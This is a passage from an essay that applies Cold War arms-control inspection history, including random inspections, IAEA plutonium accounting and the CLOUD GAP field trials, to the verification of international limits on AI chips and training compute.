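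Logs do give inspectors one advantage that Dresher's lacked. In his model, inspectors can only catch a violation while it is happening, so a party can count the inspections and cheat once they run out. A developer that has sealed its records can't do this, because inspectors can choose in December to rerun work from March. The developer has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which work they will check. But inspectors who find a violation in December may be too late to stop anyone copying the resulting model.

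*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters, instead of a limited number of inspections. Where the verifiers can't get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method must keep confirming that they are off. A violator would have no unwatched period to wait for. But the proposal resembles the self-sufficient inspection that ACDA came to doubt anyone would accept, and governments might well prefer to negotiate a quota.

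### Sites that are not on the list

All these methods sample only from what the inspected party has declared. If a country declares 100,000 chips and hides 10,000 more in an unlisted building, inspectors can check every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Dresher's warning about tampering applies here too, since leaving something off a list is the easiest way to tamper with it.

Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After this failure, the agency began planning inspections around everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities, rather than only its declared facilities.

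One Cold War approach was to sample territory. Under progressive zonal inspection, which the United States included in its 1962 proposal for general disarmament, each country would divide itself into zones and declare the weapons in each. As disarmament went on, inspectors would search a few zones at a time, covering the whole of each zone, including places the country had not declared. This was a sensible compromise between the two slogans, because inspection would increase along with disarmament.

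Suppose a country has 20 zones and spreads its hidden weapons over four of them. Inspectors who open five zones at random have a 72 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the four, and inspectors who open ten have a 96 per cent chance. If the country puts all the weapons in one zone, the chances fall to 25 and 50 per cent. A country that wanted to cheat would therefore use one zone, just as it would fill one rack with altered chips. It might also move the weapons out before inspectors arrived, which is why watching the traffic between zones took so many people, as the Inspection Study Group had found.

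A zonal plan for AI might work for medium-sized hidden data centres, with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chips. Satellites have a good chance of finding larger ones, and someone can take a few hundred chips away on a truck. A medium-sized site needs power and cooling equipment that nobody can remove overnight, so inspectors who searched a newly drawn zone could find the site even if the chips had gone. They would still have to enter buildings that have nothing to do with AI, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China allowing that at the moment.

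In 1958 Melman proposed using several inspection methods at once. A secret missile programme needs many specialised parts and processes, and inspectors can expose it by noticing any one of them. A hidden data centre similarly needs chips, transformers, cooling equipment, builders and engineers. If each of ten such needs has a 10 per cent chance of giving the project away, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. This calculation assumes that the ten are independent, but a government that controls the builders, the power company and the customs office could keep them all quiet.

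## Checking declared stocks against measurements

Random checks work on things that inspectors can count, such as missiles, shelters and chips. Inspectors can't count plutonium while it is dissolved in acid at the plants that recover it from used reactor fuel. They have to measure it and compare the result with the plant's books, a method called material accounting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the IAEA explains, a state accepts inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that inspectors can verify that none of it goes into weapons.

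### Balancing the books

To check a plant, or part of one, inspectors take the stock at the start of the year, add what came in, and subtract what went out and the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 880 kg and ends the year with 115 kg, then 100 + 900 − 880 − 115 leaves 5 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes or lost in the waste, or the instruments may have been slightly wrong.

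The plant's staff take most of the measurements. Inspectors have to repeat some of them, because a thief who took 5 kg could hide the loss by overstating the closing stock by 5 kg.

Inspectors need to know how large a gap measurement error alone could produce. Let σ stand for the typical size of that error (its standard deviation). If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they raise the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645σ, because error alone produces a gap that large in one year out of twenty. A real loss of exactly 1.645σ would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 per cent probability is another 1.645σ larger, or 3.29σ in total.

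In the small plant, σ might be 2 kg. The alarm level is then 3.3 kg, so the 5 kg gap triggers an alarm, and inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 6.6 kg.

A large commercial plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1 per cent measurement error, σ is 80 kg, the alarm level is about 132 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 263 kg. That is about 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

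| Plutonium taken in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

A state that took 8 kg, one bomb's worth, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 per cent. To detect that loss reliably, the plant would have to measure its yearly throughput to within about 0.03 per cent, but the best instruments of the 1990s had errors of a few tenths of a per cent.

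### The argument over large plants

Marvin Miller of MIT published this criticism in 1990, using the Rokkasho plant in Japan as his example, where he put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, returned to Miller's case in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and found that the IAEA still expected a 1 per cent error at reprocessing plants in 2001. He also thought that after the attacks of September 11 inspectors should accept more false alarms, as travellers do at airports. This would not help much in a large plant, because even if inspectors accepted false alarms in one of every five years without a diversion, the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall only from 263 kg to about 199 kg, enough for 25 bombs.

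James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on reprocessing plants, made a similar criticism in Physics and Society (1990). He wrote that inspections of these plants could be effective but were not. The agency was judging a plant of this size against a goal of 250 kg, based on what instruments could do in the late 1960s. Lovett thought that ordinary yearly accounting could by then achieve about 75 kg. The IAEA had decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the goal because it thought this would penalise operators who adopted better methods. Meanwhile, its inspectors were searching for falsified records at the level of 8 kg, which Lovett found rather pointless because honest records could be wrong by far more.

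The IAEA answered by citing its record. Every year since 1977, it had told its governing board that it had detected no diversion and that the board should conclude there had been none. In 1987 it had carried out more than 2,000 inspections, although many were at reactors. For large plants, a year without an alarm is almost no evidence either way. If a state takes 8 kg from a plant with an 80 kg error, the accounts give no alarm 94 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if it takes nothing.

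Lovett also blamed the budget. Whenever the agency had less money, it lowered its inspection criteria to match and then reported that it had met them. The board therefore thought the system worked and had little reason to pay for a better one.

The IAEA's officials had a better technical reply, which was that large plants could be safeguarded if operators balanced their plutonium accounts every few days. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in storage tanks, where staff can measure the volume and concentration without stopping work. Over 50 working weeks, the plant handles 160 kg a week, and a 1 per cent error on that is only 1.6 kg. Weekly tests at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year at a plant where nothing was missing, so inspectors would have to set the rate at about 0.1 per cent a week. At that rate, they could still reliably detect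 a loss of about 7.6 kg in any one week.

This is too optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring what is still inside the plant each week. Lovett cites Gupta and Bicking's estimate, also based on a 1 per cent error, of 18 kg for a theft within one week and 24 kg for a theft spread over a year. He expected better instruments to bring this down to about 8 kg.

Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who steals 8 kg over 50 weeks takes 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly measurement error. Inspectors can add up the weekly gaps and look for a drift. Random errors partly cancel, so they total about 11 kg instead of 80. But a gauge that reads 1 per cent high does so every week, and its errors still add up to 80 kg. Statisticians therefore record how the gaps behave during a trial period and look for changes afterwards. This works only if the operator is honest during the trial, because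 stealing steadily from the first day or deliberately making the early figures erratic corrupts the comparison.

The IAEA dropped its old accounting goal when it revised its inspection criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it also hid how poor the accounting was.

#### What the missing plutonium turned out to be

In one of Lyman's cases, at a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed boxes in which staff handled it, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the stuck powder from outside, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth even if all 69 kg was in the boxes. The operator refused to cut the boxes open until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the gap public. The operator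 then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

Japan admitted in 2003 that a reprocessing plant on the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium than reactor operators had supposedly sent since 1977, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent. A few months later, officials said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg had decayed into another element, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is one of the hardest things to measure.

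Accounting did detect a loss at the British plant Thorp, where a broken pipe leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium, enough for nearly 24 bombs, over some eight months. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, before any safety instrument had revealed the leak, and the plant confirmed the leak a month later. The operator had told an IAEA conference in 2001 that the improved method, frequent accounting, was fully operational there, yet the loss went unnoticed for most of a year even though nobody was trying to hide it.

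### Watching the exits

Because the accounts are uncertain, inspectors also try to make sure that no material can leave unobserved. They measure a can of plutonium once, seal it, and then only need to check the seal. Cameras cover the places where staff move containers. Inspectors also study a plant's design during construction, because a large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 openings through its radiation shielding and nobody can go in to look once the plant is running.

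The volume of liquid a thief would have to remove also helps inspectors. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from the start of the process means draining about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres is enough, so inspectors concentrate there. None of this reduces the error in the accounts, but it forces a thief to beat two systems that fail in different ways.

Uranium enrichment plants pose a different problem, one closer to AI. A hall of gas centrifuges that makes fuel for power stations can also make uranium for bombs, and if the operator brought in undeclared uranium to do it, the declared books would still balance. Inspectors therefore need to know what the machines are doing. David Swindle, in the same issue of Physics and Society, describes an approach that six countries agreed on in the early 1980s with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Inspectors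 would make four to twelve random visits a year to the centrifuge halls, and the operator would have to let them in within two hours. That was enough time to cover up trade secrets but probably too little to remove the evidence of illegal work. Seven years later, Britain and Japan were only starting to use the agreed equipment, and the Dutch and German operators were still studying it.

Routine inspections in Iraq missed a secret programme that enriched uranium electromagnetically. After inspectors uncovered it in 1991, the IAEA began taking environmental samples to test for the minute traces that nuclear work leaves behind. It also began to ask whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In South Africa, which had built and then given up nuclear weapons, this meant reconstructing almost 15 years of enrichment from operating records. The records lacked some figures that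 accountants would have wanted, and the plant's output seemed too low until inspectors allowed for long shutdowns, one of which had lasted two years. The inspectors, who were helped greatly by South Africa's cooperation, concluded that the declared stock was probably correct.

An agreement called the Additional Protocol later gave the IAEA wider rights to information and access. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even these would not be enough to find every undeclared activity. Lyman also worried that where the agency had concluded that a state had no secret activities, it could relax its deadlines for detecting a theft from the declared plants. This trade seems fair only if the conclusion about secret activities is better founded than the accounts are.

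### Estimating past production

Disarmament planners had faced the problem of incomplete declarations much earlier. A government required by treaty to declare its missiles could hide some before inspectors arrived. Records and serial numbers would help, but a government could keep a second, false set of records. For Melman's 1958 study, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tested an indirect check using regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. Inspectors would watch a factory for some months and work out how its output depended on inputs such as water and electricity. They would then put the old utility records into the same equation to estimate the factory's past output.

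For example, a factory that makes 10 missiles a month on 500 megawatt-hours of electricity uses 50 megawatt-hours per missile. If its records show that it has used 30,000 megawatt-hours in total, it should have made about 600 missiles. If that estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, a declaration of 450 would look false, but inspectors could not tell whether a declaration of 560 was.

Derman and Klein tried the method at a factory in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They found that the error could well be too large for checking a stockpile. Productivity at the factory had been growing steadily, so the ratios were different in earlier years. If output per hour rises 5 per cent a year, an inspector who applies today's ratio to labour records from five years ago will overestimate output by 28 per cent, and may accuse an honest government of hiding weapons.

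Hiding a constant share of output would also be hard to detect. In the missile example, if the factory always hides one missile in ten, inspectors see only nine a month and calculate that each takes about 56 megawatt-hours. They therefore estimate a past output of 540 missiles, the same number the cheating government would declare. Melman concluded that the problem of checking a declared stock remained "substantially unsolved". He thought early agreements might have to control new production and tolerate registered stores of old weapons.

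In the 1960s, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took up a version of this idea for the whole Soviet economy. Its international economics staff hoped that economic data could replace some inspections and so make treaties less intrusive. They sponsored research on Soviet input–output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other, and the CIA and the Defense Department paid part of the cost. They also hired the Commerce Department to study Soviet record-keeping. According to the agency's history of the period, colleagues who worked on sensors and direct inspection were sceptical.

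An input–output table allows the same subtraction as a plutonium account, but with much larger errors. If a country makes a million tonnes of some metal and its known industries use 970,000, the other 30,000 tonnes might be going into secret missiles. But a hundred missiles that each need 20 tonnes would take only 2,000 tonnes. If the table is accurate to 2 per cent, its error is 20,000 tonnes, ten times what the missiles would need. Economic data might reveal a huge rearmament, but it could not show whether a country had kept to a limit on launchers.

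### Registers of chips

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium, because each one has a serial number and inspectors can count them exactly. If a country starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, imports 30,000, sells 5,000 abroad, scraps 500 and can show inspectors 123,000 at the end, 1,500 are missing. In a plutonium plant, a gap of that size, 1.2 per cent, could be measurement error. With chips, inspectors can identify the missing ones by serial number and ask the owner about each.

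Scher and Thiergart would add existing chips to their register through declarations and visits, and track all chips with cameras or security features in the hardware. They point out that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres almost immediately if they had permission. A register could also borrow from nuclear accounting, which compares what the sender says it shipped with what the receiver says arrived. If the seller and the buyer both had to report every sale, a smuggler would need false reports from both.

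Errors in a chip register would come from people and paperwork, as companies resell servers, go bankrupt and send equipment for repair. If owners of a million chips fail to report the sale of 2 per cent of them, 20,000 chips will seem to be missing, and inspectors could take a while to tell 5,000 smuggled chips from the unreported sales. They can reduce this gap by tracing individual chips, whereas the precision of the instruments soon limits what extra work on a plutonium account can achieve.

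Current accounts of chips fall far short of this standard. Epoch AI could not trace the owners of 22 per cent of the advanced chips it counted, and even with more work about a million might remain untraced. Some of these chips belong to legal owners who have not disclosed them, so the figures are not an estimate of smuggling. But if a tenth of that million had gone to forbidden buyers, those buyers would have 100,000 chips, about three times the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Dummy servers with copied serial numbers, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, would also hide missing servers from inspectors who checked only the labels.

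Chips that report their own location could partly substitute for the central registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. This is enough to show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to Shanghai, but not that it has stayed out of Malaysia.

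The chip proves its identity by signing the answer with a secret key. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of the report Scher and Thiergart wrote there, warns that makers did not design today's chips to stop a well-funded attacker from extracting that key. Anyone with the key could answer from a cheap computer in Singapore while the chip worked somewhere else. The technology looks useful against commercial smugglers, who would have to break open every chip, but a treaty between rival governments would need stronger hardware or regular visits. MIRI wants governments to stop developing the most powerful AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate what verification can do.

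Electricity and purchasing records offer an outside check, much like Derman and Klein's. At about a kilowatt per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts. If inspectors can predict its power use to within 5 per cent, they could be off by 5 megawatts, enough to run 5,000 undeclared chips. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same percentage error could conceal only 50. Power data would therefore be good for finding large undeclared sites but poor for finding extra chips at large declared ones. Newer chips do more work per watt, so inspectors would also have to keep updating the ratio of computing work to power.

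### Accounting for what the chips did

A full count of the chips still would not show what they had been computing, and a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work even faster than a centrifuge hall can. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the owner logs every job and inspectors check parts of the log. The owner then has to show that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden training run.

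At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of this, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations remain unverified. That is well below a limit of 10²⁵ operations but above a limit of 10²⁴, the lowest that anyone has proposed. The next table shows how much of the work inspectors would have to verify to rule out a hidden run in the remaining time.

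| Chips at the site | Share to verify under a limit of 10²⁵ | Share to verify under a limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68% | 96.8% |
| 100,000 | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The large-plant problem applies here too, because a fixed percentage of error becomes a larger absolute amount as the site grows, while the amount that matters stays the same or, as training methods improve, gets smaller. Several sites could also pool their unverified time. An agreement with a low limit would need nearly perfect logs from the largest data centres, which are the most likely to hold commercial secrets. A higher limit makes the accounting manageable but allows more dangerous models.

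Inspectors can check a training log by rerunning part of it. They start from one of the copies of the weights that developers save during training and see whether they get the next copy. Both governments would have to trust the computers that do this, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. The developer could also attach to each chip a small secure processor that saves snapshots of the chip's memory, and inspectors would compare these with the declared job. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

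Less intrusive signals, such as power use and network traffic, are weaker evidence. Training and answering customers' questions tend to produce different patterns in both. If the owner let inspectors see the code for a while, they could learn the patterns each kind of work produces on those machines and later recognise them from outside. But a government could try to disguise training as something else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power data alone would reliably detect this. The method also has the same weakness as the plutonium trial period, because inspectors learn only from the jobs the owner chooses to run while they watch.

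Material accounting works for plutonium because matter is conserved, so a good enough measurement would show that a kilogram had left the plant. Counting chips doesn't show how they were used, because a chip that has spent three months training a forbidden model looks the same afterwards and is still there. If nobody recorded the work at the time, no later measurement can detect it, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes return and find traces of old work on the walls.

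The weights are harder still to account for, since someone can copy them and leave the original in place. The stock at the end of the year would then match the stock at the start despite the theft. Inspectors would have to watch the exits, as they do with sealed cans of plutonium. In principle, they could count the data that leaves a building. A centre that sends out 100 million answers of 5 kilobytes each sends 500 gigabytes a day. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic, a one-terabyte model would take 200 days to get out, though an employee could carry it out on a disk in one trip.

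## Testing inspection methods in the field

The sampling formulas assume that inspectors will recognize a violation when they see it, and material accounting assumes that they know how large their instruments' errors can be. Inspectors' detection rates and instrument errors can't be calculated, so someone has to measure them. In 1962 the Inspection Study Group thought that existing technology could support an arms agreement, but its members were struck by how little anyone knew about how well the equipment would work in use. The inspection system they outlined was probably more thorough than necessary, and some parts duplicated others, but they couldn't say which parts a treaty could do without until somebody had tried them.

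In their view, officials had to take equipment "off the shelf, into the field" and try each piece alone and in combination, under conditions close to a real inspection, because studying a device's physical properties was not enough. For example, a camera's specifications show whether a tank will be visible in a photograph, but not whether a tired inspector will count the same tank twice after its crew moves it to another shed.

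ACDA and the Defense Department set up Project CLOUD GAP in 1962 to run such trials. The department was an obvious partner because treaty inspectors would be examining its bases and weapons, and it could lend people and equipment. The project had a small staff and a modest budget, so it chose its first trials largely on practical grounds.

### From Fort Hood to Nevada

The first trial ran at Fort Hood, Texas, from October 1963 to March 1964. Teams of four inspectors lived on the base and counted its armoured vehicles, with a good deal of freedom to move around. The trial's main purpose was to give the project experience, and it produced a manual of procedures for resident inspectors. In the spring of 1964 other teams watched a large troop movement from seven ground posts and 41 reconnaissance flights. The army made no effort to hide, and the weather and terrain were favourable, so this tested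 the easiest case.

In a later, harder trial, from September 1964 to March 1965, inspectors at four American missile plants tried to work out how many missiles each plant was making and shipping. The organisers varied how far inspectors could go into the plant and how often they came, from once a month to continuously. Teams had one to 14 members, and plant staff tried to deceive them. Among other things, the organisers wanted to know whether inspectors who had to stay at the fence could still verify shipments, and how much it helped to have the plant's own declaration.

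How often inspectors visit matters a lot because a missile can leave a plant in a day. An inspector who comes on one random day a month has about a 3 per cent chance of being there when an undeclared missile leaves. The INF Treaty later provided for permanent monitors at missile plants.

In 1967, teams in Arizona and Nevada searched for signs of underground nuclear tests from the ground and the air, and sampled the air and soil for radioactive gas. The results were directly relevant to the old argument over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three. If five of 20 suspicious events are secret tests, seven inspections have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming that every team sent to the right place finds the evidence. If a team finds it only half the time, the chance falls to 63 per cent. With three inspections, it falls from 60 per cent to 34.

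The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) credited its trials on conventional forces with producing the first quantitative measurements of inspection, but its history of the period omits the figures, and it classified most of the reports. The main exception is Field Test 34, in which inspectors tried to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes. ACDA declassified most of the final report after a freedom-of-information request, and von Hippel (1990) summarised it for other researchers in *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development*.

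### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

The United States had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg. Each side would get the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons in front of the other's inspectors. The Americans wanted to know whether such a demonstration would be convincing and what secrets it would reveal. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the field test they ran to find out.

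Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors, nearly all of them serving military officers, followed 72 objects through four weapons plants. Forty were real weapons due for retirement, and 32 were fakes built from practice bombs, a training missile and dummy shells. The objects came in four identical batches of 18. Teams of two or four inspected them at four levels of access, each of which added something to the one before:

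| What inspectors could do | Real weapons judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and measure the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Study X-ray pictures | 95% | 62% | 112 |

At the lowest level of access, the inspectors were right 49 per cent of the time. They would have been right 56 per cent of the time if they had called every object real, because 10 of the 18 objects in a batch were real. They called 15 per cent of the real weapons fake and identified only 3 per cent of the fakes, although the rules told them to call a weapon real unless they had a reason not to. If such errors are independent, a host who honestly presents ten real weapons has an 80 per cent chance of at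 least one false accusation. With X-rays, the chance is still 40 per cent.

The table also overstates how well the inspectors would detect real cheating, because it averages over four kinds of fake. The organisers designed three to be detectable at successive levels of access and one, a modified Hawk missile warhead, to pass as real at every level. A government that wanted to cheat would use only the Hawk type. No team judged a whole batch correctly, and the best got 17 out of 18 right. Fifteen specialists from the weapons laboratories later judged the same evidence on paper, and when that evidence included X-rays they did no better than the officers. They got everything right only when given a description of full access to the dismantling, and even then some were only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would explode with full force.

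#### What the inspectors could have learned

Classification experts from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, watched every step and counted the secrets it exposed. Inspectors could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar by measuring an antenna on its casing, and they learned the size of nuclear components from empty shipping containers. One team picked up a speck of material in a room that staff had cleaned, and laboratory analysis revealed another secret. On average the inspectors noticed only 56 per cent of the exposed secrets, but the Soviet Union would presumably send better specialists.

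The agency then calculated how many secrets would leak in a purpose-built plant with standard tools, covered antennas and mixed debris. The number fell from 34 to 1 at the lowest level of access and from 60 to 5 at the third, but only from 112 to 59 with X-rays. The third level therefore looks like the best compromise, since adding X-rays improved the detection of fakes by nine percentage points but exposed 54 more secrets. The agency instead recommended the lowest level if secrecy mattered most and complete access if certainty did. The case of the Hawk warhead lends some support to that advice.

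#### Who controls the laboratory

The clearest result came from the laboratories where inspectors checked the uranium and plutonium from the dismantled weapons. The host's staff secretly interfered with 187 of 504 operations on samples, adjusting instruments by remote control, adding impurities and swapping chemicals while inspectors watched. The inspectors caught seven of these attempts, or about 4 per cent.

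If each attempt really carried a 4 per cent risk of detection, a host who cheated on 48 operations would have about an 84 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and the agency thought this would worry an evader. But most of the seven detections came from faulty equipment or careless staff. In one case a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed a part overnight. The host corrected such mistakes as it went along. The first group of inspectors made six of the detections, the second made one, and three professional scientists who came last made none.

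The interference usually made samples look about 2 per cent richer in uranium-235 than they were, and specialists thought a host could reach 5 per cent before skilled analysts noticed. On a transfer of 60,000 kg, that would let a government keep back roughly 1,200 to 2,900 kg, or 47 to 114 IAEA significant quantities. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded, before a treaty depended on it, that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory.

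Inspectors also compared the weight of the weapons that went in with the weight of the scrap and material that came out, and the two did not match. The largest discrepancy in a batch was 800 pounds, which was 3 per cent of the batch's weight but equal to 93 per cent of the weight of all the uranium and plutonium recovered from it. The plants had used different scales and record systems, and some inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds.

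According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), the agency's staff had expected the trial to be "of doubtful value". It took 43 person-years of work, which seems reasonable for a result that would have changed the terms of a treaty. Aftergood notes in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* that the trial produced more than a thousand pages and has since been largely forgotten.

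### Congress ends the joint project

In September 1967, while inspectors were still working on Field Test 34, Congress used the defence appropriations bill to make the Defense Department withdraw from CLOUD GAP. The project became a division of ACDA, which had to reimburse the department for everything it supplied, including soldiers' pay. ACDA also replaced the joint steering committee with an interagency advisory committee.

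In the summer of 1968, American and British teams inspected ground and air forces around Salisbury Plain in southern England, in the first trial held abroad. Earlier trials had mostly tested one method at a time. In this one, several complete systems, which combined inspectors, aircraft and unmanned sensors in different ways, each examined the whole area independently. The trial also served as a demonstration for NATO officials.

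Another trial concerned a data link for unmanned sensors at nuclear plants. If inspectors rely on remote instruments, the host may try to change the signal on its way out. ACDA planned to have specialists study the link for weaknesses, then use any they found to attack it in a simulated nuclear plant. Studying the link first made sense because an attack by people who don't understand a device proves little.

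The cost of field trials also led ACDA to develop VISTA, short for Visual Inspection Simulation Techniques for Analysis. Field trials can cover only a few conditions, and four team sizes, three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and four levels of access already make 144 combinations. VISTA's designers meant to reproduce trials of conventional forces on a computer, check the results statistically against the real ones, and then use the model for untested conditions. The comparison was essential because a model of how people spot tanks can be accurate for Texas but wrong for a German forest. Such a model also could not predict a careless remark by a technician.

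### A trial with the other side

Americans played all the inspectors in Field Test 34, so it could not show what Soviet inspectors would ask for or what a Soviet host would refuse. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 provided that evidence for nuclear tests. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two governments had been arguing about how to measure explosions near the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists can calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens.

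The experiment forced both sides to work out how to bring foreign instruments and scientists into a secret site, and to agree on what the instruments could record. In 1990 they brought the treaty into force, with measurements at the test site as one of the permitted methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, cites the experiment as a model for AI verification.

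However, neither host had any reason to falsify the explosion it had invited the other to measure. The experiment showed that the two governments could work together at a test site, while CLOUD GAP had looked for ways to fool inspectors. A verification system needs both kinds of trial, and ACDA had recommended an order for them in 1969. It advised a full rehearsal with American inspectors, in the same plant and with the same types of weapon, before any foreign inspectors came.

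### What AI researchers have tried

A chip can already prove its identity to an outsider and show that its security updates are current. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this platform attestation. OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic went further in their demonstration of private checks by inspecting one another's code and running it on private data from more than one of them. Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain that knowledge, and a developer who sees the test in advance can train the model to pass it.

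Harack also argues that software can do better than human inspectors because it keeps only the information it is coded to keep, while people remember what they see. Inspectors who could only measure the outside of a bomb were still exposed to 34 secrets, which supports his argument. But the organisations in the demonstration wanted it to succeed, so it resembles the 1988 experiment more than Field Test 34.

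#### Rerunning the work

Several other experiments deal with rerunning a developer's declared work. This is difficult because computers round numbers, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Large models do billions of such additions in parallel, and their order can vary, so an honest rerun can give a slightly different answer. A developer could therefore disguise cheating as a rounding difference.

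Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can reproduce a model's output bit for bit if the developer records enough about how it ran. The verifier can use different Nvidia chips from the developer's, because software can imitate the rounding of the original chips, and the developer doesn't have to slow the model down. The method fails if the software uses operations whose order varies unpredictably. Checking for an exact match is more like counting than measuring, so inspectors avoid most of the measurement error they face with plutonium. The result covers inference, and training would need its own trials.

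A rerun checks only the work that the developer declares. To show that a machine did nothing else, inspectors could occasionally wipe its memory. They would send it enough random data to fill all its memory and storage, then ask for the data back. A machine that had kept a hidden program would not have room for all the data, so it would fail. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments that engineers at Amodo have begun on Nvidia's H200 chips. The post estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to write to. Wiping one tray of its processors without the disks would take about 43 minutes.

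Whether a treaty could use the method depends on how long the wipe takes. A full wipe once a month would take up about 3 per cent of the machine's time, and a 43-minute wipe about 0.1 per cent. But an owner could still hide data on the disks after the shorter wipe, so inspectors would have to remove the disks or watch everything that moves to and from them.

#### Pilots and attackers

Other researchers want to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing devices called taps on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working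 paper from MIRI, combines such taps with reruns on several different computers, memory wipes and physical monitoring of the site. Both designs still need to be built.

Amodo Design was doing part of this in the summer of 2026, with a pilot that combined network taps with reruns on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing was running the test most like CLOUD GAP. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that Lucid installs its checks in a government-funded research institute whose computers are doing real work. The institute's own team then attacks the checks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. Lucid and the institute agreed on rules for publication before testing began, and Amodo Design writes that the team will publish failures as well as successes.

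Publishing the results is at least one improvement on CLOUD GAP, because ACDA's reports were mostly secret and nobody outside government could learn from its mistakes or check its scores. Future cheats can also learn from published results which tricks worked, but for a technology this young, the benefit to the people building the defences is probably larger.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilots first, then attacks by the best teams available, such as intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, and only then mass production. They put pilots first because the best attackers have little time to spare. Field Test 34 suggests bringing in some attackers earlier, because its inspectors worked competently and still missed nearly everything the host's technicians did.

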